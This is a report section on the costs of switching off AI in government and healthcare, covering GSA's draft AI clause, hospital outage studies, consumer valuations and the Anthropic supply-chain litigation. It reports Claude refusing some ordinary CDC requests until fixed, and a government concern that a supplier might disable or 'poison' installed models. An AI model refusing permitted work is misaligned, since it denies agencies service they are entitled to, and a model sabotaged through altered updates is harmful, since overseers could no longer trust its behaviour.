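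GSA tried to solve this with a single clause that would cover both contractors that sell AI to the government and those that only use it in government work. It published a draft, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems", on 6 March, a week after the Claude order, and gave the public two weeks to comment, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA contractors* (2026).

Several parts of the draft would make it easier to leave a supplier. Suppliers would have to use open, standard data formats and interfaces, and could not use proprietary formats that need an extra licence. They could not use government data to train models for anyone else. The government would own the configurations and workflows contractors develop specifically for it, so an agency could hand them to the next supplier.

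Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, fully supports exit rights. She defines real portability as the government's ability to recreate its essential data, relationships and workflows with another provider. She objects to a further ban on proprietary technologies that create dependence, because it would tell companies how to build their products instead of ensuring that customers can leave. She also thinks the draft claims too much ownership, including of improvements and feedback that a supplier could hardly separate from its own system.

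The parts she supports would mainly reduce the one-off transition work, and would do less to limit the output lost while staff adjust to a new model.

Other parts of the draft could leave agencies with fewer suppliers to switch to. Contractors would have to use only American AI, although the draft leaves unclear whether, for example, an American model trained on data processed abroad would qualify. Each contractor would also be responsible for compliance by the companies behind its product. Tillipman gives the example of a small firm that sells a document-analysis tool built on Claude and would have to make sure that Anthropic complied. *GSA's new AI clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, warns that existing schedule holders would have 60 days to accept the terms or lose their place, and that violations could expose them to triple damages under the False Claims Act. Large companies can absorb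 those risks more easily than small ones.

The draft also addresses the dispute behind the Claude ban. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that a supplier would have to license its system for any lawful government purpose and could not refuse requests under its own discretionary policies, although it would not have to retrain its model. A company that insisted on limits like Anthropic's might not be able to sell through GSA. Tillipman adds that some refusals exist because the supplier doesn't trust its model on medical or legal questions. The draft prohibits discretionary refusals and requires truthful answers. It doesn't specify who bears the loss if a supplier removes a safeguard and an agency relies on a wrong answer.

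The licence would be irrevocable for the length of the contract. That would protect an agency from being cut off by its supplier in a dispute, but it might also discourage a developer from withdrawing a model after discovering a dangerous fault, which O'Brien, Ee and Williams want developers to remain able to do. A lawyer might argue that replacing a faulty model with a safe one is not a revocation. It would be better to write that into the clause, and to require the supplier to provide a tested fallback.

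Agencies could negotiate changes to the data and ownership terms in individual orders, but Tillipman expects most to accept the standard text. GSA's September agreement with OpenAI includes GSA's AI terms and conditions, which the agency describes as a way to safeguard government data. Its announcement doesn't mention portability. The exit right it advertises is that agencies make no spending commitment, which lets them stop paying but doesn't help them move their work.

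## What happens when hospitals or agencies lose a system with no replacement ready?

When ransomware (malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays) shuts down a US hospital's computers, the hospital treats roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week, and patients already in its beds become more likely to die there. Losing an AI tool overnight would probably do much less harm today, because most such tools are add-ons to systems that would keep running without them. No public body seems to have given up all its AI at once, so the nearest evidence comes from sudden failures of other software.

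Comparing the loss of AI to a cyberattack could lead us to overstate or understate the harm. An attack can take away records, scans, laboratory results and telephones together, while a hospital that switched off its AI scribe would still have all of them. But a hospital under attack can postpone operations because it expects its systems back within weeks, whereas an institution that gave up AI for good could not postpone the work indefinitely.

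### Change Healthcare: when payments stopped

Change Healthcare passes messages, including insurance coverage checks, claims and payments, between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and handles 15 billion transactions a year. On 21 February 2024 a ransomware group disabled much of its service.

The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024) reports a survey sent to every US hospital, which nearly 1,000 answered between 9 and 12 March. Of those, 94% reported financial damage and 82% cash-flow problems. Among hospitals with cash-flow problems, nearly 60% put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more, and 44% expected it to last another two to four months. About three-quarters of respondents reported a direct effect on patient care, and nearly 40% said patients had difficulty getting care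 because insurers' checks, such as prior authorisation, were delayed.

Switching suppliers helped little in the short run. Two-thirds of hospitals found it difficult or very difficult to move to another clearinghouse (a company that forwards claims to insurers). Most had improvised other ways to get paid, but 81% called these only somewhat successful and 11% called them unsuccessful.

The association lobbies for hospitals, and the hospitals hit hardest had the most reason to reply, so these figures may be too high. A second survey asked hospital technology leaders how badly patient care had suffered. *How the Change Healthcare hack affected patient care*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 13% saw no effect, 40% saw some, and 20% chose one of the two most serious answers. Both surveys suggest that most hospitals noticed an effect on patients and a minority had serious trouble, but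 neither measured whether patients' health got worse.

Hospitals could still examine and treat patients without Change Healthcare, so they mainly lost income. AI tools that handle claims or approvals could fail in the same way. If a company reviewing treatment requests for Medicare's WISeR pilot went offline, patients could wait for answers even though their doctors and hospitals were ready to treat them. Medicare could end the wait by suspending the approval rule, which is easier than building a substitute.

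### CrowdStrike: one faulty update, hundreds of hospitals

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors companies' computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers, and those that installed it crashed. Technicians had to repair each machine by hand, which took some organisations days.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues used a monitoring system they had already built to detect ransomware attacks. Every three hours it checked which of a hospital's internet addresses responded. It also tested the connections that let other software read patients' records. The researchers counted a hospital as disrupted if far fewer of its addresses than usual responded or if its record connection stopped responding.

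By this measure, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) had disruptions. Of the 1,098 services that went down, the researchers classed 239 (22%) as patient-facing, including systems for viewing records, scans and fetal monitoring. Another 57% were either judged irrelevant to care or could not be identified, so the number of patient-facing services may be higher. About 58% of the outages found by the address checks ended within six hours, and 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

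The scans detected these signals from outside the hospital, so staff may still have been able to open records internally while the outside connection was down. The scans could also miss systems behind firewalls or in the cloud. Tully and colleagues measured lost systems but did not measure how many patients waited longer or came to harm.

Some AI tools depend on the record connections, which stopped responding at 299 hospitals. An AI scribe that relied on such a connection could not have filed its notes, even if the scribe company's own systems had no fault. Losing only the scribe is less serious, because hospital staff can still open the records and type.

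### What ransomware does to patients

The strongest evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which matched a database of ransomware attacks to Medicare claims. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%.

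*Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, explains the method, using 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Hospitals can't predict when an attack will come, so the researchers could compare patients affected by an attack with similar patients elsewhere at the same time. In the first week, ambulance arrivals at attacked hospitals fell by 26% and revenue from outpatient scans fell by 44%.

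The effect on deaths in that version is also uncertain. Compared with other hospitals in the same state, the death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about 8 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Compared with hospitals that were attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points, or about 12 per 1,000. The increase was larger in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, and larger among Black patients.

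The working paper found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have delayed some discharges, so that very ill patients died in hospital instead of soon after leaving. If so, the increase in hospital deaths would overstate the lives lost. The attacks could also have caused extra deaths that the 30-day measure was too imprecise to detect.

Attacks also affect nearby hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two San Diego emergency departments during the month in 2021 when a neighbouring group of four hospitals was recovering from an attack. The table compares the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks during it.

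| Measure at the two unaffected departments | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals over four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

Stroke patients got a brain scan as quickly as before, so the departments seem to have protected the most urgent cases while other patients waited longer. The study had no comparison group, and visits were still 239 a day in the four weeks after the attacked hospitals recovered, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

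*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries. One study found that after a cyberattack on a hospital, the share of patients brought to neighbouring hospitals after a cardiac arrest who survived without serious brain damage fell from 40% to 4.5%. This conflicts with the working paper by McGlave and colleagues, which found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. Both could be right, because cardiac arrest patients are a small share of all patients and every minute of delay matters for them.

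Other studies found no effect on deaths. One compared an attacked hospital's results across years. Another looked at the week of the 2017 WannaCry attack on England's National Health Service, though that attack was stopped in less than a day. Death counts also leave out disruptions to care. Straw and colleagues describe cancer patients whose radiotherapy stopped partway through, and clinicians who had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory.

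Published studies may miss much of the harm, because staff usually report safety incidents on the computers that the attack has disabled. Straw and colleagues looked for missing cases in Reddit posts, which supplied 184 of their 316 examples of harm. Nobody can check most of those accounts, so they are better evidence of which kinds of harm occur than of how often they occur.

### How a hospital works without its computers

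Hospitals call the period without a system "downtime". Many have written procedures for it, but somebody first has to recognise the failure and tell staff to switch to them. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019), describe an eight-hour failure at an intensive care unit in London. The unit had its own plan, but the hospital had no general one, and only parts of the network failed, so staff took longer to work out whether the fault was in the network or the unit's main server.

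Staff then turn to a read-only copy of the records. The London unit had an offline chart that staff could open from any networked computer, and backup computers that could print it if the whole network failed. A penicillin allergy recorded ten minutes after the copy's last update won't appear in it, so clinicians have to ask about allergies again.

Staff record new orders, notes and test results on paper. When the system returns, someone has to type them in, or the permanent record will have a gap. Nurses and doctors interviewed for *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* said they did this after their regular shift and found it time-consuming.

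The backlog of paperwork grows the longer a system is down. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful attack at more than 24 days, at a cost of about $10 million. If a hospital has 400 inpatients and each one's daily paperwork takes 20 minutes to type in, 24 days of downtime would leave 3,200 hours of typing, or a week's work for 80 people. Some hospitals might type in only the essentials and scan the rest, which would be quicker but would make the scanned notes harder to search.

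A planned shutdown can cause very little disruption. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its main system for 90 minutes from 2 a.m. Staff had advance notice, a separate program for looking up records and an emergency prescribing system. They needed to issue only 22 prescriptions, each of which took about 19 minutes to carry out. The same outage at 10 a.m. without warning would have been much harder to manage.

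Drills are meant to prepare staff for unplanned outages. A ward might work from paper for an hour on an ordinary day to check that the forms are current and that staff can find them. Straw and colleagues cite a study in which resident doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems struggled to switch to paper. Younger nurses described similar distress on social media and thought older colleagues coped better. So the number of staff who can work without a system may shrink every year, even if the written procedure stays the same.

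It is unclear how many hospitals or agencies have added AI tools to their downtime procedures. For an AI scribe, the addition could be short: a blank note template, a reminder to jot down the main points during the visit, and longer appointments until the scribe is working again. Doctors would also need a way to finish notes for visits the scribe had recorded but not yet written up.

Agencies would find it harder to cope with losing an AI system if it handled a step that nobody watches. They would need a list of those steps, someone to take over each one, and a way to find cases that stopped halfway. Many agencies couldn't write that list today, judging by the gaps in Treasury's AI inventory and in what Veterans Affairs (VA) knows about its chat tools.

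A hospital could also lose its AI tools and patient records at the same time. During a ransomware attack, a doctor who normally relies on an AI scribe would have to write notes by hand for weeks, without access to old ones. The trials of scribes in ordinary clinics don't cover that situation.

### Have AI suppliers' interruptions stopped a public service?

In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 to comply with a US order about foreign nationals. This is the clearest case of a frontier model disappearing without notice. The order cited national security concerns, according to Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (2026). It reached Anthropic on the evening of 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, and also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Customers waited 19 days for full service to return.

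The effect on customers depended on how they used Fable 5. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, new chats moved to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, so people could keep chatting with a slightly older model. Chats already open on Fable 5 ended with an error. Requests from other companies' software also failed, so programs that called Fable 5 by name stopped working until their developers chose another model.

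Neither report mentions a hospital or agency that lost a service. A British minister said the suspension had affected customers in both countries, but am.ee's account of his remarks doesn't identify any public body. Some public bodies may have had minor disruption that went unreported, since an office that switched to Opus 4.8 would have had little reason to tell the press.

The case is a weak test of dependence because few institutions could have built a work process around Fable 5 in three days, and the older models they had been using the week before still worked. Users of Mythos 5 may have lost more. Anthropic reserved that model for vetted government cyber defenders and research partners, who might not have been able to do the same work with Opus 4.8.

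In September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause on tool use by its most capable models. It is unclear whether any clinic or agency was using an affected model. If one was, its staff could still have used the model to answer questions and draft text, but agents that searched files or updated other programs would have stopped working.

Ordinary outages at model and scribe suppliers are probably much more common than government orders, but they are hard to trace. A doctor whose scribe fails for an afternoon writes the notes herself and goes home later. She has no reason to file a safety report unless a patient is harmed, and the hospital may never connect a poor note to the outage. Hospitals could measure the effects cheaply by logging each scribe failure and comparing that day's note times, unfinished notes and cancelled appointments with a normal day's.

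### What makes a sudden loss severe

The effect of losing a system depends mostly on whether people can still do the task without it. A surgeon can't see a fracture without a scan, and a radiotherapy machine can't deliver the right dose without its data, so losing either can stop treatment altogether. A doctor who loses an AI scribe still knows what the patient said and can write the notes. An agency that lost a chatbot for drafting letters would be slower but could still send them.

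Staff who can do a system's work themselves may still not keep up with the volume. An analyst can read an intercepted message as well as a model can, but she can't read 500 in a morning.

If an office cuts staff after adopting an AI tool, an outage can leave a lasting backlog. For example, a benefits office might have 100 caseworkers who each decide 10 claims a day. With an AI tool, 60 people can decide the same 1,000 claims, so the office lets 40 go. If the tool then fails for ten working days, the remaining staff can decide only 600 claims a day, and the office falls 4,000 claims behind. When the tool returns, they can only keep up with new claims unless they work more than usual. If they work 10% more, they can clear 100 old claims a day and catch up in another 40 working days.

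If the office had kept all 100 caseworkers, it could have gone back to the old method with no backlog, provided they remembered how. But it would have given up the staff savings that are often the reason for buying the tool. A compromise is to keep enough trained people for urgent claims, such as those from people with no other income, and to decide in advance which claims can wait.

The harm also depends on how many sites share a supplier. In San Diego, patients could go to other emergency departments because those hospitals' computers still worked. If one failure had hit every hospital in the county, ambulances would have had no unaffected hospital nearby. Rural patients already have to travel further for an alternative. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away from attacked rural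 hospitals than from attacked urban ones.

The American Hospital Association found that the effect of the Change Healthcare attack on a hospital varied with its cash reserves, its reliance on Change and whether it had other suppliers. Cash gives a hospital time to find a replacement, but a second supplier shortens the wait only if staff can use it straight away. Two-thirds of hospitals found it hard to switch after the attack.

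AI scribes could repeat this pattern on a smaller scale in places that rely on one supplier, as NHS England's Midlands region does on Heidi. If Heidi failed one morning, each doctor would lose only a little time, and patients would probably notice mainly late appointments. The risk would be greater if practices had shortened their appointments because of the scribe, since they would all fall behind at once and could not send patients to one another.

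Buying from two companies helps less if both depend on the same model or cloud service. To know whether having two scribe suppliers also protects it if a model is withdrawn, VA would have to ask each company which models it uses and how long changing them would take.

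## Is switching off AI costlier here than in consumer use?

Switching off AI probably costs more per user where work processes are built around it, as in Maven, than where people use a chatbot at home. Most estimates also put a doctor's loss from going without a scribe above the average consumer's loss from going without any AI. But far more people use consumer chatbots, so losing all of them would cost more in total. The worst harm would probably come from switching off AI in institutions, because patients and benefit claimants can't choose different software when a hospital's or agency's tool stops working, though this judgement has the least data behind it.

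The effect of switching off AI depends heavily on whether users lose one company's models or all AI. The best evidence on consumers is about losing every AI tool for a month, while the Pentagon lost one supplier and replaced it with others.

### How much consumers rely on AI

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). Including people who use only other companies' products, the total is probably over a billion. GenAI.mil, the largest government deployment with a published count of active users, had about two million in its busiest reported week.

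*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much money consumers would want in return for giving up AI. In March 2026 the researchers asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. The median was only about $11, so half of users would give up AI for a month for that much or less. Multiplying the average by 12 months and 115 million adult users gives $172 billion a year.

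Twelve per cent of respondents refused even $500, and the researchers capped each person's loss at $500, so this group contributes about $60 of the $124.50 average. If each of them would actually want $1,000, the average would rise to about $185. Frequent AI users also wanted more than people who rarely use it, with a median about $37 higher after adjusting for other differences.

These are answers to a survey question, and people might behave differently if they had to go without AI. The researchers also point out that a year without AI might cost a user more than twelve separate months would. By July the annual total had risen to $183 billion, according to *What is generative AI worth?* (Nguyen, 2026), but only because there were more users. The value per user had fallen slightly since March.

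Consumers who use AI seem to use it about as often as public employees who do. In the March survey, 44% of users said they used it frequently. Gallup's figures for the end of 2025 imply that 49% of public-sector employees who used AI did so at least several times a week. The two surveys define frequent use differently, so the gap means little. But the similar rates are a reason to doubt that a typical civil servant with a chatbot depends on it much more than a typical home user.

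### The four parts of the cost, side by side

The table applies the switch-off formula, C = T + L × D + H, to four uses of AI. The third column is for a month with no AI, and the fourth is for the loss of only one supplier.

| Use | Transition work (T) | Loss per user from a month without AI (L × D) | Time to a substitute if one supplier goes (D) | Who else could suffer (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
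| Military workflow | Rebuilding and retesting each workflow, plus security approval | No measurement | 220 days for Claude at the Pentagon | Troops, allies and civilians near a target |
| Agency desk assistant | New accounts, plus moving staff's own tools | $0 to $520 | 0 to 7 days at HHS and State | Few people, unless the tool feeds decisions |
| Clinical scribe | Training, note templates and a connection to the EHR | $67 to $864 | Probably weeks | Patients who lose appointments |
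| Consumer chatbot | Opening another account | Median $11, mean $124.50 | Minutes | Few people besides the user |

The dollar figures and the Pentagon, HHS and State timings are based on data, some of it poor. The other entries are judgements. The range for a desk assistant comes from the two British evaluations of Copilot. If users save 26 minutes a day and their time costs $60 an hour, switching it off for 20 working days loses $520 of each user's time. The Department for Business and Trade's evidence is consistent with a loss near zero.

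Institutions clearly face more transition work than consumers. A Maven analyst with a workflow built on Claude can't simply switch to Gemini. Respondents to the consumer survey used 2.6 AI products on average, and at least half used two or more, so many people already have a substitute. Neither the number of products nor the choice between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude made a significant difference to how much money they wanted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this may mean that the average user finds one tool about as good as another.

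The security approval that slows a switch in government also protects the public, so a government can't eliminate the delay without accepting more risk. Some staff will substitute tools their agency hasn't approved. That shortens D for the employee, but it may send government data to a company not permitted to hold it.

Institutions also have an advantage over consumers because they employ people who did the work before the AI arrived. According to Afshar and Baumann, 55 of the 66 clinicians in the Wisconsin trial had typed notes by hand and 56 had used templates. They could presumably do so again. Hospitals have downtime procedures and agencies have managers who can reassign work, while a freelancer who loses a chatbot has to work out what to do alone.

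### When consumers want the old model back

Consumers can feel a loss even when they get a substitute immediately. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that some users treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and complained so strongly that OpenAI temporarily restored it for paying users. OpenAI later announced that developers would lose access to the model in February 2026.

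*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts about the change and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them (27%). Other users had practical complaints, and one called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected reactions in Japanese and English, including one from a Japanese user who "cried all morning".

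*Empathy Is Not What Changed* describes the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost ability. The other evidence only partly supports that. People who had spent weeks tuning prompts for GPT-4o lost the same kind of work as the Pentagon's developers, on a smaller scale. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme, including how OpenAI managed the change, such as how much notice it gave and whether the replacement was ready.

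For somebody who wants GPT-4o's manner, D may never end, even though the technical switch took no time. It is hard to estimate how many people feel this way. The 57,000 posts amount to about one for every 16,000 weekly ChatGPT users, but most people who miss a model won't post about it, and a few may have posted many times.

### A health system without its scribe for 30 days

Suppose a health system has 1,000 clinicians who use an AI scribe, and the scribe stops working for 30 days, 20 of which are clinic days. Each clinician sees 20 patients per clinic day, and an hour of their time costs $120. That is close to what American family doctors earn. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put their mean wage at $115.77 an hour in May 2023, and Wagedex's *Family Medicine Physician Salary* gives a median of $117.39 from the bureau's figures for May 2025. The true cost is higher because employers also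 pay for benefits and overheads. If these add a third, every dollar figure below rises by a third.

In the UCLA trial, the Nabla scribe saved about 23 seconds a note, or 7.7 minutes a day for a clinician writing 20 notes. At that rate, without the scribe, the 1,000 clinicians would need about 2,560 extra hours over the 20 days, worth $307,000.

Other studies of scribes give very different answers.

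| Evidence on time saved | Extra minutes per clinician per day | Extra hours in total | Value at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial, DAX | 1.7 | 560 | $67,000 |
| UCLA trial, Nabla | 7.7 | 2,560 | $307,000 |
| Study of five academic centres | 16 | 5,330 | $640,000 |
| Wisconsin trial, Abridge | 21.6 | 7,200 | $864,000 |

The highest estimate is about 13 times the lowest, although DAX's saving was too small to distinguish from zero. Even the two statistically significant trial results differ almost threefold. Consultant360 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.55 hours a day for the Wisconsin estimate, which would put the loss between $408,000 and $1.32 million.

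The size of the loss depends as much on the number of patient visits as on the choice of trial. The figures in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* imply that each doctor with Nabla had only about 300 visits in two months, because many academic doctors spend only part of the week in clinic. At that rate, the loss in the Nabla case falls from $307,000 to about $115,000.

The cost of switching off AI also depends on the type of clinic. Rotenstein and colleagues found that adopters in primary care saved about 27 minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, while surgeons saved seven. A health system made up entirely of primary care clinicians would lose about $1.08 million in 30 days without AI, compared with $280,000 for one made up of surgeons.

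The transition work would probably be modest. If each clinician needed an hour to set up the scribe again or learn a replacement, T would be $120,000. That is over a quarter of the combined cost in the Nabla case and about an eighth in the Wisconsin case.

Some patients would also wait longer. Adopters in the five-centre study saw about half an extra patient a week, so the health system might lose roughly 2,000 of its 400,000 appointments. Some clinicians probably saw those extra patients in the time the scribe saved, so adding the lost appointments to the lost hours would count part of the loss twice. The lost appointments would reduce billing by $167,000 (range $87,000 to $248,000), which the health system could offset by no longer paying for the scribe.

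The cost would be much higher if managers had shortened appointments so that each clinician could see one more patient a day. Without the scribe, clinicians would have to work late, rush or cancel 20,000 appointments over the 30 days. No trial has tested such a schedule. A hospital estimating its own cost should check whether it has changed its schedules before choosing which trial to believe.

### Cost per user and total cost

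Divided among 1,000 clinicians, the estimates range from $67 to $864 per clinician for the month. Three of the four are above the consumer average of $124.50, and all four are above the consumer median. But at UCLA's actual patient numbers, the Nabla figure is about $115, slightly below the consumer average. Losing a scribe therefore costs more per user than losing consumer AI for clinicians who see patients all week, but this is doubtful for other clinicians.

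The two figures also don't measure quite the same thing. The consumer figure is the money people say they would want in return for going without AI, which can include the value of enjoyment and convenience. The scribe figure covers only time, so it leaves out the exhaustion that both trials suggest scribes reduce. Doctors might name a much larger sum if asked the survey question about their scribe.

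For Maven, we can only calculate how much time an analyst would have to lose to match the $864 in the Wisconsin case, which is about 43 minutes a day at $60 an hour. That loss seems likely for staff who went back to searching large datasets in Excel, but unlikely for those who mostly looked at the map. An hourly wage is also a poor measure of what an analyst's work is worth during a war.

The totals are further apart. Consumers' $183 billion a year is about $15 billion a month. If there are a million practising doctors in the United States and three in ten use a scribe, a month without scribes would cost them about $260 million, even at the Wisconsin rate. Federal agencies could lose about $1.8 billion a month if all 3.4 million people with access to AI saved 26 minutes a day. That figure is much too high, because many people with access rarely or never use AI. Even using it, consumers would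 lose more than seven times as much as doctors and agencies combined.

Nearly half of the people in the consumer survey used AI for work, and some of them may have been civil servants or doctors, so the groups may overlap. Halving the consumer total to allow for this would still leave it well above the figure for government and healthcare.

If only one supplier were switched off, consumers' losses would exceed those of government and healthcare by less, or not at all. About 19% of the survey's respondents used Claude, which would be about 21.6 million Americans. If moving to another chatbot cost each of them $5 worth of time and annoyance, they would lose about $108 million in total. The Pentagon has not published what it spent on removing Claude, and its contractors' costs are also unknown, but the two together could plausibly exceed $108 million, so it is unclear which group would lose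 more.

### The worst that could happen

Unlike consumers, who choose their chatbot and can leave it, patients don't choose their hospital's software, and people claiming benefits can't take their claims to another agency. A failure in an institution can therefore hurt people who never used the AI and may not know it was involved. They also can't prepare for the AI's withdrawal.

The ransomware studies show how serious it can be for a hospital to lose its systems, but those hospitals lost records and scans as well as typing aids. Losing AI alone would probably be severe only if an institution had built the tool into an essential step, cut the staff who used to do that step, and had no tested replacement. Some of these conditions already exist. Wisconsin's hospital system gave up most of its human scribes, and the Pentagon had no second model approved for Maven when it ordered Claude removed.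 But Wisconsin's doctors can still write notes, and the Pentagon kept Claude running until it had substitutes.

The consumer losses above exceed the institutional losses by about $13 billion a month. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, withdrawing AI from clinics and agencies would have to cause about 1,300 deaths a month to close that gap. No published evidence on AI scribes or on Claude's removal suggests a number near that. This calculation treats a small inconvenience to millions of people as equal to a few deaths, which many people would reject.

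Switching off consumer AI could also cause serious harm. Someone who relies on a chatbot for emotional support might be in crisis when it changes or disappears. In March 2026, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reported that no published study had measured the claims behind the GPT-4o protest, so there is little basis for estimating how often this happens. But among 900 million weekly users, a harm that affected one in a million would affect 900 people.

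## Is AI in government and healthcare harder to withdraw politically?

So far, having government customers has given individual AI suppliers little political protection. President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth forced Claude out of military operations during a war, and civilian agencies obeyed the same order within days. AI as a whole is probably harder to withdraw, because most of the officials who could order a withdrawal want more AI, and the rules that could compel them have broad exceptions. The evidence for this is thin, since few public bodies have tried.

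### One dispute under two laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws at once. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on the same day, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" technology that an agency buys |
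| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Struck down | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a company from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The section doesn't let him bar a company from other agencies. It also doesn't let him order defence contractors to stop all business with the company, as Hegseth did on 27 February when he forbade them "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

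On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked Hegseth's order, Trump's order to all agencies and the Section 3252 designation. Her injunction returned matters to where they stood before 27 February but left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay.

### Why Judge Lin called it retaliation

Lin's final ruling on 27 August went further. The government's case relied entirely on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that the company might "poison"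 a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before use, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss the problem.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech, but Lin found that it hadn't proved this. Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance. Nobody raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for its higher risk rating.

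The government's best counterargument is that Hegseth's ultimatum was about contract terms. He threatened the designation if Anthropic refused "all lawful uses", and he might have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin answered that the government had undercut this argument by claiming in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the risk. The day after the formal designation, Michael was still trying to close a deal.

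Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. According to Mondaq, she thought the risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could have "readily dispelled". Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The ruling treated agencies differently depending on how they had stopped using Claude. Lin found that Treasury, State, GSA, Homeland Security, Energy and three others had issued final orders without legal authority. HHS, Veterans Affairs, NASA, Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission won on this claim because the record showed only interim steps. VA, for example, had suspended access on 3 March "until further guidance is received". Suspending a tool therefore carries less legal risk than cancelling it, and is easier to reverse.

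### What the appeals judges disagreed about

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to pause the Section 4713 designation. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict". The war therefore made the court less willing to stop Claude's removal, even though it had also made Claude valuable to troops.

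In September the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Their decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the law targets hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority read the word neutrally, as roughly to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, so a company's motive doesn't matter. They had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she had ruled on a different law.

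The majority's worry has some basis in fact. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so some limits are in the model as well as the contract. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court cited past refusals like these, even though Anthropic had resolved them, and noted that the company could in theory supply altered updates.

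Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the same list of verbs and the law's history in Congress that the law was aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to be a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, highlights this warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

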